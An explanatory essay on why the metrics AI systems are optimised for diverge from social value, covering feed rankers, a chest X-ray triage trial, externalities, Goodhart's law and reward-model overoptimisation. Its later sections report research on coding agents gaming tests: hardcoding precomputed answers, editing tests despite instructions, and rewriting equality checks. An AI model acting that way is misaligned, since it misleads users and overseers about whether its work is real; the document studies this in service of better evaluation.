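# How the metrics AI systems are optimised for diverge from social efficiency

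## What are AI systems optimised for, and what does "socially efficient" mean?

Developers build an artificial intelligence (AI) system by choosing something they can measure, such as prediction error, clicks, approval ratings or money saved, and adjusting the software until it scores well. Regulators and the public care more broadly about the good and harm the system does to everyone it affects. Economists call a use of AI *socially efficient* when it maximises total benefits minus total costs across all those people. Improving the score often increases this total. For example, a spam filter that makes fewer mistakes benefits nearly everyone who uses email. But a better score doesn't always mean a larger total, and when it doesn't, an organisation may use AI more or less than is best for everyone taken together.

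*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) starts from the observation that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective, while the people around it have many objectives, some of them in conflict, so almost any system produces winners and losers. The "single objective" is itself a simplification. People apply at least three kinds of metric to an AI system, ranging from the mathematical objective used in training to the financial results of the company that runs it, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

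### Three metrics in one news feed

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes Feed SR, the model that now ranks posts for most of the feed traffic on LinkedIn, which has more than 1.2 billion members. When a member opens the feed, other software first gathers about 500 candidate posts. Feed SR then uses up to 1,000 posts the member saw earlier, and what the member did with each, to estimate how likely the member is to take various actions on each candidate. These actions include liking, commenting, sharing and pausing on the post for longer than a set time, which LinkedIn calls a "long dwell". LinkedIn multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts by the total, then applies some business rules to make final changes.

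The *training objective* is the quantity that engineers adjust a model's parameters to improve. For Feed SR it is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for bad predictions. Take one post and one action, and let p be the predicted probability and y be 1 if the member took the action and 0 if not. The penalty is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

A prediction of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.11 if the member takes the action and about 2.3 if the member does not, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. This penalty does not favour engagement, since a model that correctly predicted that a member would ignore every post would score very well. The push towards engagement comes from the weights in the ranking formula, which lie outside the penalty, and from the way LinkedIn chooses between versions of the model. Kasy points out more generally that prediction is usually only a step towards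 a decision.

Engineers choose between versions of a model using a *selection metric*, and LinkedIn uses two in turn. The first, computed on stored data, is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen post that the member lingered on above one that the member did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The engineers compared dozens of designs this way and found that a simple linear final layer lowered the long-dwell AUC by 1.2 per cent. They then put the best design through an A/B test, in which some members get the new ranker while others keep the old one. Time spent rose by 2.10 per cent, and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52 per cent. The increase in time spent was largest among daily users (2.38 per cent), smaller among monthly users (0.82 per cent) and undetectable among new members. An average like this can favour a version that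 mainly suits people who already use the product a lot.

Hertel and colleagues give several cases in which the metrics disagreed. A member who spends over 15 seconds on one post is more likely to do the same on the next post in that session. The training data included the member's responses to neighbouring posts, which do not yet exist when the model ranks a live feed, so the model was learning a pattern it could not use. The engineers fixed this by shuffling the posts within each session. An earlier design used a large language model to read each post as text and answer questions such as whether the member would click. It looked promising on stored data but never beat the existing ranker online. It worked well for posts from outside a member's network but struggled with posts from inside it, because a text prompt is a poor way to convey how close two members are.

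The *operator metric* is the measure by which the organisation running the system judges it or earns money from it. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, lists LinkedIn revenue growth in its fiscal 2026 annual report among the metrics it uses to assess performance and allocate resources. That revenue rose by 11 per cent, but it comes from recruiting tools, advertising, premium subscriptions and sales tools, so the feed can account for only part of it. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) also reported strong engagement and double-digit member growth. An extra minute in the feed may or may not sell an advertisement or bring a subscription closer. The A/B results published by Hertel and colleagues cover time and reactions, not revenue.

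Most of these metrics are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for an outcome that somebody wants. The image-sharing site Pinterest wants its users to keep coming back over the long term, but returns are rare, come late and are hard to credit to any one recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for early signals that predict return. It examines users who were active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, to find which behaviour came before a change to three or more active days in each of the next two. About 4 per cent of these users made that change.

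Clicks on images and light browsing across many categories looked like signs of loyalty until the team divided each user's actions by the number of images shown and compared that rate with the user's own recent habit. Both then became bad signs, while saving images and exploring a subject in depth stayed positive. The data are observational and the predictive model is only moderately accurate (an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70), so the findings do not prove that rewarding clicks drives users away. They do give Pinterest reason to doubt clicks as a measure of loyalty, even on purely commercial grounds. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it the target, but here clicks were a doubtful measure even before that.

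Some hospitals in England have tried an AI tool that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* reports that earlier tests of the tool found high sensitivity (it catches most abnormal images) and high specificity (it clears most normal ones), the usual metrics for selecting such tools. Patients need an earlier diagnosis, an outcome that has nothing to do with profit. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether prioritisation led to earlier diagnosis in five hospital trusts, switching it on and off by day at random over 93,326 X-rays. The median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation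 and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way.

UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays...*, an account by the research centre that supported the trial, quotes Woznitza: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." England's national standard asks for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and only 477 scans in the study met that standard. Faster reporting can matter when the CT scan follows quickly. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases for a same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

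### What goes into the social total

So far the yardstick has been what the operator wants. *Social value* is benefits minus costs summed over everyone affected, with a stated weight on each person's gains and losses. For a small change in policy or technology, Kasy writes the resulting change in social welfare as

dF = Σ ωᵢ · dVᵢ,

where dVᵢ is the change in the welfare of person i and ωᵢ is the weight on that person. To put very different effects on one scale, economists often express dVᵢ in money, by asking what change in income would matter just as much to the person. In Kasy's example, someone who is indifferent between two apples and 3 euros values the apples at 3 euros.

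Efficiency, as used here, is the special case in which every dollar gets the same weight, so it depends on the total gain and not on who receives it. Suppose a scheduling tool gains a company's owners $10 and costs its cleaners $6. Adopting it is efficient because the total rises by $4, and it would be equally efficient if the cleaners gained the $10 and the owners lost the $6. The owners could pay the cleaners $7 and leave both sides better off, but efficiency does not require them to. If each of the cleaners' dollars had a weight of 2, the weighted total would fall by 2 (10 − 12 = −2).

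Kasy thinks equal weights are hard to defend, since they treat an extra euro for a billionaire as equivalent to one for a starving person. Governments often consider more than the equal-weight total. The UK government's *Green Book 2026*, its guide to appraising public projects, defines social value as all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing, and includes distributional effects. It counts UK residents, though people disagree about whose welfare should count. The equal-weight total is still a sensible place to start, because it separates waste from unfairness. An assessor who cares about distribution can then change the weights and recalculate the total.

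The *socially efficient level* of use is the amount at which one more use would add as much social cost as social benefit. Economists call the benefit of one more use the marginal benefit and its cost the marginal cost. As long as the marginal benefit to society exceeds the marginal cost, more use increases the net benefit to society. The most valuable uses usually come first, so marginal benefit tends to fall as use grows, and at some point it equals marginal cost.

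### Costs and benefits that the decision leaves out

An operator acting in its own interest also stops where marginal benefit equals marginal cost, but it counts only its own benefits and costs. The difference is *externalities*, costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision. Korinek and Balwit (2022) say in *Aligned with Whom?* that an AI system creates an externality whenever it affects others without their agreement and without compensation. For example, a surveillance system that intrudes on passers-by creates a negative externality, while a research tool creates a positive one if its discoveries help far more people than those who pay for it.

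The efficient amount of a harmful externality is seldom zero. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a system that displaces some jobs but creates so much value that it may be well worth having. They also discuss a subtler effect, called a pecuniary externality, in which AI reduces demand for some kinds of labour and wages fall. Roughly, each dollar a worker loses in wages is a dollar gained by an employer or a customer. The loss therefore cancels out in an equal-weight total but still has a large effect on a weighted one.

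An *internality* is a harm that people impose on themselves, through a bias or a lack of self-control, and do not take into account. For example, someone might open a feed for five minutes and stay for forty, leaving the next day's presentation unwritten. This may harm no one else, so it need not involve an externality. Metrics based on behaviour miss the harm too. In the most common economic approach, as Kasy describes it, people choose whatever gives them the most utility, and that utility also counts as their welfare. A company that treats forty minutes of use as forty minutes of benefit makes much the same assumption. If half of that time was a lapse that the user regrets, some of what an A/B test records as a gain is a loss.

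### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone

In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds, according to whose goals these are. *Direct alignment* is consistency with the operator's goals, whether or not this harms others. *Social alignment* is consistency with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

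Two of their examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted develops an algorithm to screen résumés and removes race from the training data because he wants it to be free of racial bias. Its hiring decisions are still biased, because it picks up race through names, addresses and schools that correlate with it. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the algorithm does not do what Ted wanted. Mark develops a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and keeps using it after he finds out that it greatly increases political polarisation. This is a failure of social alignment, because the model does what Mark wanted but harms others.

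Korinek and Balwit then change one detail of Mark's story, so that the polarisation dismays him. They classify this version as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the model too narrow a goal. Since the model and the harm are the same in both versions, an outsider cannot tell from the harm alone which problem a system has. The distinction matters because a dismayed Mark needs better engineering, and perhaps a better metric. If he is indifferent, he already has the engineering he wants, and only outside pressure, such as law, social norms or customers leaving, will change what he does.

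Ted's case also shows that one system can fail in both ways, because the rejected applicants bear a cost that they never agreed to.

Two gaps can separate a metric from social efficiency. The *measurement gap* is the difference between what the metric records and what the operator wants, as with Pinterest's clicks and the faster X-ray reports. The *private-social gap* is the difference between what the operator wants and what is good for everyone affected. Closing the measurement gap does not always help the public, because an operator that profits from something harmful can use a better metric to do more of it.

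Social alignment is also a looser standard than efficiency. An equal-weight sum can in principle rank any two outcomes, but Korinek and Balwit doubt that a society has such a complete ranking, since its members disagree and no voting rule reliably turns their preferences into a consistent order. In practice, they call a system socially aligned if its choices do not contradict the rankings on which society broadly agrees, for example that saving lives is desirable. Much AI use will involve choices on which there is no such agreement.

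### Overuse, underuse and misuse

An influential source for the idea that a society can have too little AI as well as too much is *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), an ethical framework by a committee of European experts. It holds that good *use* of AI creates opportunities. *Underuse* means using AI below its full potential for the wrong reasons, such as fear, ignorance or misplaced concern, so that society loses benefits it might have had. Possible forms include heavy-handed regulation, under-investment and a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. *AI4People* distinguishes inadvertent *overuse* from wilful *misuse*, and attributes them to misaligned incentives, greed, geopolitical rivalry and malicious intent. It also warns that fear of overuse or misuse can itself cause underuse.

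These definitions mostly concern motives rather than amounts of use. "Full potential" is a poor benchmark, since a hospital that used AI wherever the technology allowed would very likely be using too much. In marginal terms, overuse is use beyond the socially efficient level, where the last uses add more social cost than social benefit. Underuse is use below that level, where some further uses would add more social benefit than social cost. Neither definition depends on bad intent or fear. Misuse is best defined by purpose, as Floridi and colleagues define it, because it makes no sense to ask how many email scams per day would be the right number.

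The same system can be overused for one task and underused for another, and the chest X-ray trial may contain an example. Using the tool to reorder the queue brought no detectable gain in diagnosis or treatment, and Woznitza and colleagues describe the costs as considerable and avoidable. They advise against it in this setting, which amounts to a finding of overuse for that task. But the tool also flagged X-rays from 53 cancer patients whose radiologist's report had been normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the tool and the radiologist had flagged an abnormality. The tool may therefore be underused as a second reader, though the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a post hoc analysis. Acting on every flag would also be wasteful, because the tool and the radiologist disagreed on 30 per cent of all X-rays, and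 expert review found something to act on in only about a quarter of those disagreements.

A hospital that followed every flag would order too many CT scans. This is *over-provision*, too much of the thing that an AI system allocates, and it is distinct from overuse of the AI. A hospital could run the tool on the right number of X-rays and still over-provide scans because it had set the alarm threshold too low. It could even underuse the tool and over-provide scans at the same time, by reading too few X-rays with it and scanning too many of the patients it flags. In both cases, the hospital should raise the threshold rather than cut back on AI. Similarly, a feed can over-provide provocative posts even if software is the right way to rank them.

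### A worked example

Suppose a hospital sends q hundred cases a day to an AI tool. It starts with the cases where the tool helps most, so the benefit to the hospital of one more case falls as q rises. Suppose this benefit is 12 − q dollars and each case costs the hospital $2. The hospital adds cases until the benefit of one more equals its cost, 12 − q = 2, which gives q = 10, or 1,000 cases a day.

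Each case may also harm other people in ways that do not appear in the hospital's accounts, such as the worry and lost time of patients whom the tool wrongly flags. If that harm is $3 a case, the full cost of a case is $5, and 12 − q = 5 gives an efficient level of 7. The hospital therefore overuses the tool by 300 cases a day. At q = 8, one more case brings a benefit of $4 and costs the hospital only $2, so the hospital gains by continuing even though the full cost to society is $5.

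The total loss is the sum of the shortfalls on those 300 cases. The shortfall rises from zero at q = 7 to $3 at q = 10, so the sum is the area of a triangle, ½ × 3 × 3 = 4.5. Because q is in hundreds, the loss is $450 a day.

Suppose instead that each case has no such harm but brings an uncounted benefit of $2, perhaps because an early warning also protects the patient's family from infection. The social benefit is then 14 − q, and solving 14 − q = 2 gives an efficient level of 12. The hospital still chooses 10, so it underuses the tool by 200 cases a day. The loss is ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, or $200 a day.

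| Uncounted effect per case | Hospital's choice | Efficient level | Result | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 cases | 1,000 cases | Efficient | $0 |
| Harm of $3 | 1,000 cases | 700 cases | Overuse | $450 |
| Benefit of $2 | 1,000 cases | 1,200 cases | Underuse | $200 |

The hospital behaves the same way in every row, so its behaviour alone cannot show whether it uses too much or too little AI.

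A tool can be overused and still do more good than harm. Even with the $3 harm, 1,000 cases a day produce a social value of $2,000, compared with $2,450 at the efficient level and nothing under a ban. Overuse therefore loses society $450 a day, while a ban would lose it $2,450.

The people who gain from a correction are also different from those who pay for it. Cutting the number of cases from 1,000 to 700 spares outsiders $900 of harm a day and costs the hospital $450. In the other example, raising the number from 1,000 to 1,200 brings outsiders $400 and costs the hospital $200. Both changes increase efficiency, but the hospital will not make either if it considers only its own gains and losses. The efficiency criterion doesn't determine whether anyone should compensate it.

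All of this assumes the hospital knows its own benefit. If it relied on a misleadingly high accuracy score and thought the benefit was 13 − q when it was 12 − q, it would send 1,100 cases a day and lose $50 of its own money, with no outsider involved.

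## Why does a metric come apart from the value it stands for?

The hospital in the worked example could send too many cases to the AI tool because the accuracy score overstates how accurate the tool is, or because the tool harms patients in ways that don't show up in the hospital's accounts. A hospital can have both problems at once, and their effects may then add up or partly cancel.

Let M be the benefit of one more use as the metric records it, V the benefit to the operator and S the benefit to everyone affected. Then

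M − S = (M − V) + (V − S).

The left side is the total divergence between the metric and social value. On the right, M − V is the measurement gap and V − S is the private-social gap. The equation is true by definition, but useful because either gap can be negative.

### Two errors that cancel

In the version of the example with $3 of uncounted harm a case, the hospital sends 1,000 cases a day and the efficient level is 700. Suppose the hospital's dashboard omits some of the staff time the tool saves, understating the benefit by $3 a case. The hospital then sees a benefit of 9 − q dollars instead of 12 − q, adds cases until this equals its cost of $2, and stops at 700. It reaches the efficient level by accident, because the measurement gap of −$3 offsets the private-social gap of +$3.

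An analyst then corrects the dashboard. The hospital now sees the true 12 − q and expands to 1,000 cases, and the loss to society of $450 a day returns. Correcting the metric has lowered social value. Economists call this a problem of the second best, where removing one distortion can do harm while another remains.

A correction can also help. In this example, if the two gaps sum to g dollars, the hospital misses the efficient level by 100g cases and society loses $50g² a day. In the table, the harm stays at $3 and the dashboard's error varies.

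| Dashboard's error per case | Cases sent per day | Loss per day | Loss after correcting only the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates by $8 | 200 | $1,250 | $450 |
| Understates by $3 | 700 | $0 | $450 |
| None | 1,000 | $450 | $450 |
| Overstates by $2 | 1,200 | $1,250 | $450 |

Correcting the dashboard makes society worse off only if the dashboard understated the benefit by less than $6. Someone who knows that the dashboard is wrong, but not in which direction or how the tool affects patients, can't predict whether correcting it will help. Correcting the dashboard and also charging the hospital $3 a case would bring the hospital to 700, whichever row it started from.

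Much of the AI literature treats the two gaps as a single quantity, M − S. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), for example, calls an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) separates the two gaps. In its economic model, firms own AI agents that divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Owners care about profit, not the proxy score. Diverted capacity also raises the chance of an economy-wide loss, and each owner takes that chance as given.

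Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, which weakens the agents' incentive to divert capacity. If all firms verify more and keep the same AI capacity, welfare may not rise. More useful AI work makes firms want more workers, which raises wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so some of the diversion returns. But a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare. The model is entirely theoretical and its mechanism differs from the one in the hospital, but in both cases the value of better measurement depends on what other problems are present.

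### Goodhart's law

So far the measurement gap has been a fixed number of dollars, but in practice it often grows as people or software optimise the metric harder. The economist Charles Goodhart described this in 1975. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how several central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became the target. Thomas and Uminsky point out that training a deep-learning model makes a measure the target by definition.

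A metric can be a poor proxy from the start, even without pressure to optimise it. Researchers who searched medical records for predictors of stroke found that accidental injury, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies ranked high. The records contained diagnoses of stroke rather than strokes themselves, and a diagnosis depends on whether a patient can afford a doctor, takes time off to see one and gets the right tests. The model had largely learned who uses health care, though nobody had gamed the metric.

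In other cases, a metric diverged from the value it stood for because people were under pressure to improve it. English hospitals in the 2000s had waiting-time targets for their emergency departments. Official figures showed that they saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey reported being seen that fast. Some hospitals had kept patients queuing in ambulances or cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency room. The American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products per customer as a sign of long-term relationships and pressed its staff to raise it, which led to 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Thomas and Uminsky add that technology companies collect clicks and viewing time in settings designed to be addictive, which makes these numbers a poorer guide to what users want. These examples show how metrics can fail, but they can't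 be used to estimate how often, because all of them are failures.

Thomas and Uminsky also summarise a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which has four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: the metric contains noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing lucky noise.
- *Extremal*: the metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values.
- *Causal*: the metric and the goal move together without the metric causing the goal. Holding a match to a thermometer does not warm the room.
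- *Adversarial*: people who know the metric manipulate it.

The regressional case has a simple formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use to interpret their experiments. Suppose a score equals true value plus an independent error, both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and both average zero. The expected true value of something that scores m is then

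m × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the value, the expected value is 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the score. Something that scores 5 is worth 4 on average, and something that scores 10 is worth 8. The gap between score and value doubles from 1 to 2, but the option with the higher score is still the better choice. A widening gap is therefore not in itself a reason to stop optimising, because further optimisation does harm only if there is some other problem.

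### Metrics that leave something out

A metric can omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that maximises a proxy covering only some of them. In its example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being very hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Total value is the sum of the four attributes. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four attributes to sum to at most 100.

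Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total value of 17.6, and that no attribute can go below zero. The machine raises the first pair at the expense of the second. Total value peaks at 20, when all four reach 5. The proxy doesn't measure total value, though, and at 10 it can still rise, so the machine continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The proxy and total value are then both 14.1, which leaves total value lower than at the start.

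Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. They assume that people's utility rises with every attribute, that more of any attribute uses up a shared, limited resource, and that the machine pushes the proxy to its limit. If the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, which may still be tolerable. Their main theorem adds the condition that, roughly, no feasible gain in one attribute can keep compensating for ever larger losses in another. Optimisation then eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that this guarantee fails without the condition.

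The assumptions leave several ways to avoid the harm. An omitted attribute is safe if it doesn't compete with the measured ones for resources. Reducing a spam filter's errors, for example, doesn't take anything away from people's friendships. Stopping the optimisation early also helps, as the peak at 20 shows, and so does changing the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who updates the proxy at regular intervals can gain even from a machine that behaves as badly as the proxy allows.

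The omission is a measurement gap if the company running the platform wants a healthy community, and a private-social gap if only users and their neighbours want one.

### When a few large errors decide the outcome

Even a metric that leaves nothing out can fail if its errors are occasionally very large. Suppose a developer tests several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. A version's true value is usually equal to its score and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. But one version in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test and scores 101 despite being worthless. Score and value still have a correlation of 0.99 across all versions, which would reassure most developers, yet the developer will keep a worthless version if any of those tested exploits the flaw.

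| Versions tested | Chance that a worthless version wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 90 |
| 30 | 3% | 94 |
| 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0 |

Testing more versions at first raises the winner's true value, then lowers it, while the winner's score keeps rising. If the test had small, normally distributed errors with the same overall variance (about 3 points either way) instead of the rare flaw, the winner would be worth about 99 on average, whether it came from 1,000 versions or 10,000. The two tests have about the same correlation with true value but distribute their errors differently.

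El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure mathematically as the goal plus a discrepancy. They show that how the measure relates to the goal among the highest-scoring options depends on the discrepancy's *tail*, which is how quickly its probability falls as it gets larger. The normal distribution has a thin tail, so very large discrepancies almost never occur. A power law, which describes the sizes of cities, for example, has a heavy tail, in which very large discrepancies are rare but frequent enough to matter.

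When the goal and the measure's error are both normally distributed, selecting harder on the measure keeps improving the goal. When the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, the goal improves up to a point and then stays flat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this *weak* Goodhart. With the same bounded goal and power-law errors, the goal rises and then falls, eventually to the level a random choice would give, which they call *strong* Goodhart. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, however, the measure indicates the goal very well among the highest scores, because an extremely high score most likely reflects extremely high value.

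In the heavy-tailed case, a rule of thumb is that when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The corresponding formula for normal errors gives a limit of roughly one in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. An assessor who knows only that a metric has a 0.99 correlation with the goal therefore knows very little about whether it is safe to optimise.

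These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the measure still raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between the two among the top options shrinks to zero. They call this *benign* Goodhart. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, a somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this case. Heavy tails are a warning sign, but how the errors relate to the goal also matters.

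Feedback from users may create such a link. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. Their measure of satisfaction used the right starting tastes but underestimated the drift, and its correlation with actual satisfaction was 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best scored 56,539 for actual satisfaction, while the one that ranked highest on the measure scored 986. They call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real platforms, which seems right because it represents each piece of content as a single number.

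### Experiments with reward models

The best-known experiments concern language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, which is an imperfect proxy for the quality of an answer because people sometimes prefer flattery.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied what happens to the real goal as the proxy score rises. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on the labels and optimised answers against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest ("best-of-n").

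They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

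where α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, after which the proxy score keeps climbing while the gold score drops. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score and reduced the damage. They also note that small independent errors of the normal kind could not have produced the fall, so heavier-tailed noise or another of the Goodhart mechanisms must have been at work.

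That was in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M here is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is well below log M, the developer is leaving improvement on the table, and if K is well above it, further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's mistakes.

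They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. When the labels were free of noise, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. The gain grows slowly with more data. In the idealised formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the gain by only about 41 per cent. Because they recorded the peak for each proxy, their law describes how high the gold score rises, not how steeply it falls after the peak.

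Both studies use another AI model, the gold model, as the ground truth. This makes the curves clean, but it may hide errors that the gold model shares with the proxy and that a human would notice. The experiments also cover only the measurement gap, because even a gold model that perfectly captured what raters like would leave out everyone else.

### Coding agents that pass the tests

Researchers can check this more directly in software, because they can write tests that the AI never sees. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs largely by itself. Users often judge it by whether its program passes a set of tests.

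*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests combined these features as a real user would. The difference between the two pass rates estimates how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

The agents nearly always did very well on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. In one task, an agent had to build a compiler for the programming language C. It first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned answers computed in advance, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the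 hidden ones. As in the toy example with 10,000 versions, the search procedure kept whichever candidate scored highest on the visible tests, so it kept the table and discarded the compiler.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Much more often, an agent built each feature separately to pass its own test, and the features then failed to work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Some of the gap between visible and hidden test results therefore reflects limited ability rather than exploitation of the tests, although a customer who relies on the visible tests is misled either way. The worst gaps (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

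Neither more search nor better visible tests reliably closed the gap. Adding tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured whether models exploit tests, separately from whether they are able to solve the tasks. It altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. On a benchmark of realistic repairs to large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54 per cent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to.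 Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or changed how the program checked whether two values were equal.

How often the models took shortcuts depended heavily on the conditions. When they could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, their average success on the original, solvable tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent, but their rate of shortcuts on the contradictory ones also rose, from 33 to 38 per cent. Letting the models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate of shortcuts from 54 to 9 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated shortcuts but worsened performance on the solvable tasks.

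More capable models tended to have smaller gaps in SpecBench but took more shortcuts in ImpossibleBench. These findings are compatible because a better programmer needs fewer shortcuts when a task is feasible and may be better at finding them when it isn't. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the percentages have probably changed. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has taken a shortcut. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues shortcuts by coding agents, describes an agent that shaped part of its repair to a date-handling library around the settings it saw in the visible tests. That code might work for everyone or only under those settings.

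### When is a proxy good enough?

People routinely use imperfect metrics without disaster, and the same research explains why. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so light optimisation produced a real improvement. When a metric's errors are thin-tailed and unrelated to the goal, even heavy optimisation keeps improving the outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies only if the metric omits something that competes with the measured attributes for the same resource. A metric that meets all of these conditions is good enough for most purposes, and a mild failure of one may not matter much if the others hold.

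A developer usually knows how much optimisation was applied, measured by the number of versions compared or the KL divergence. The tail of the errors is harder to see. In the toy example, a random sample of 100 versions would contain no worthless one about 90 per cent of the time, but examining the winner closely would expose the problem. Audits should therefore concentrate on the highest-scoring versions, using evidence that played no part in the selection, as SpecBench does with its hidden tests.

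Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, think this is too optimistic for general-purpose AI. They argue that some misspecification is inevitable because nobody can write down everything people want from such a system. They add that nobody can know the tail of the error distribution when they can't express the true goal, so nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful. They regard strong Goodhart as a plausible default and call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise these systems.

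Their point about advance knowledge is strong, because Gao and colleagues could predict the turning point only by fitting their curves to a gold score. The claim about the default is weaker, because the theorems cover particular distributions and nobody has measured the tails for a deployed general-purpose system. The argument is also weaker for narrow tools whose outcomes people eventually observe. For example, a hospital can find out which patients had cancer and stop using a score that no longer predicts it.

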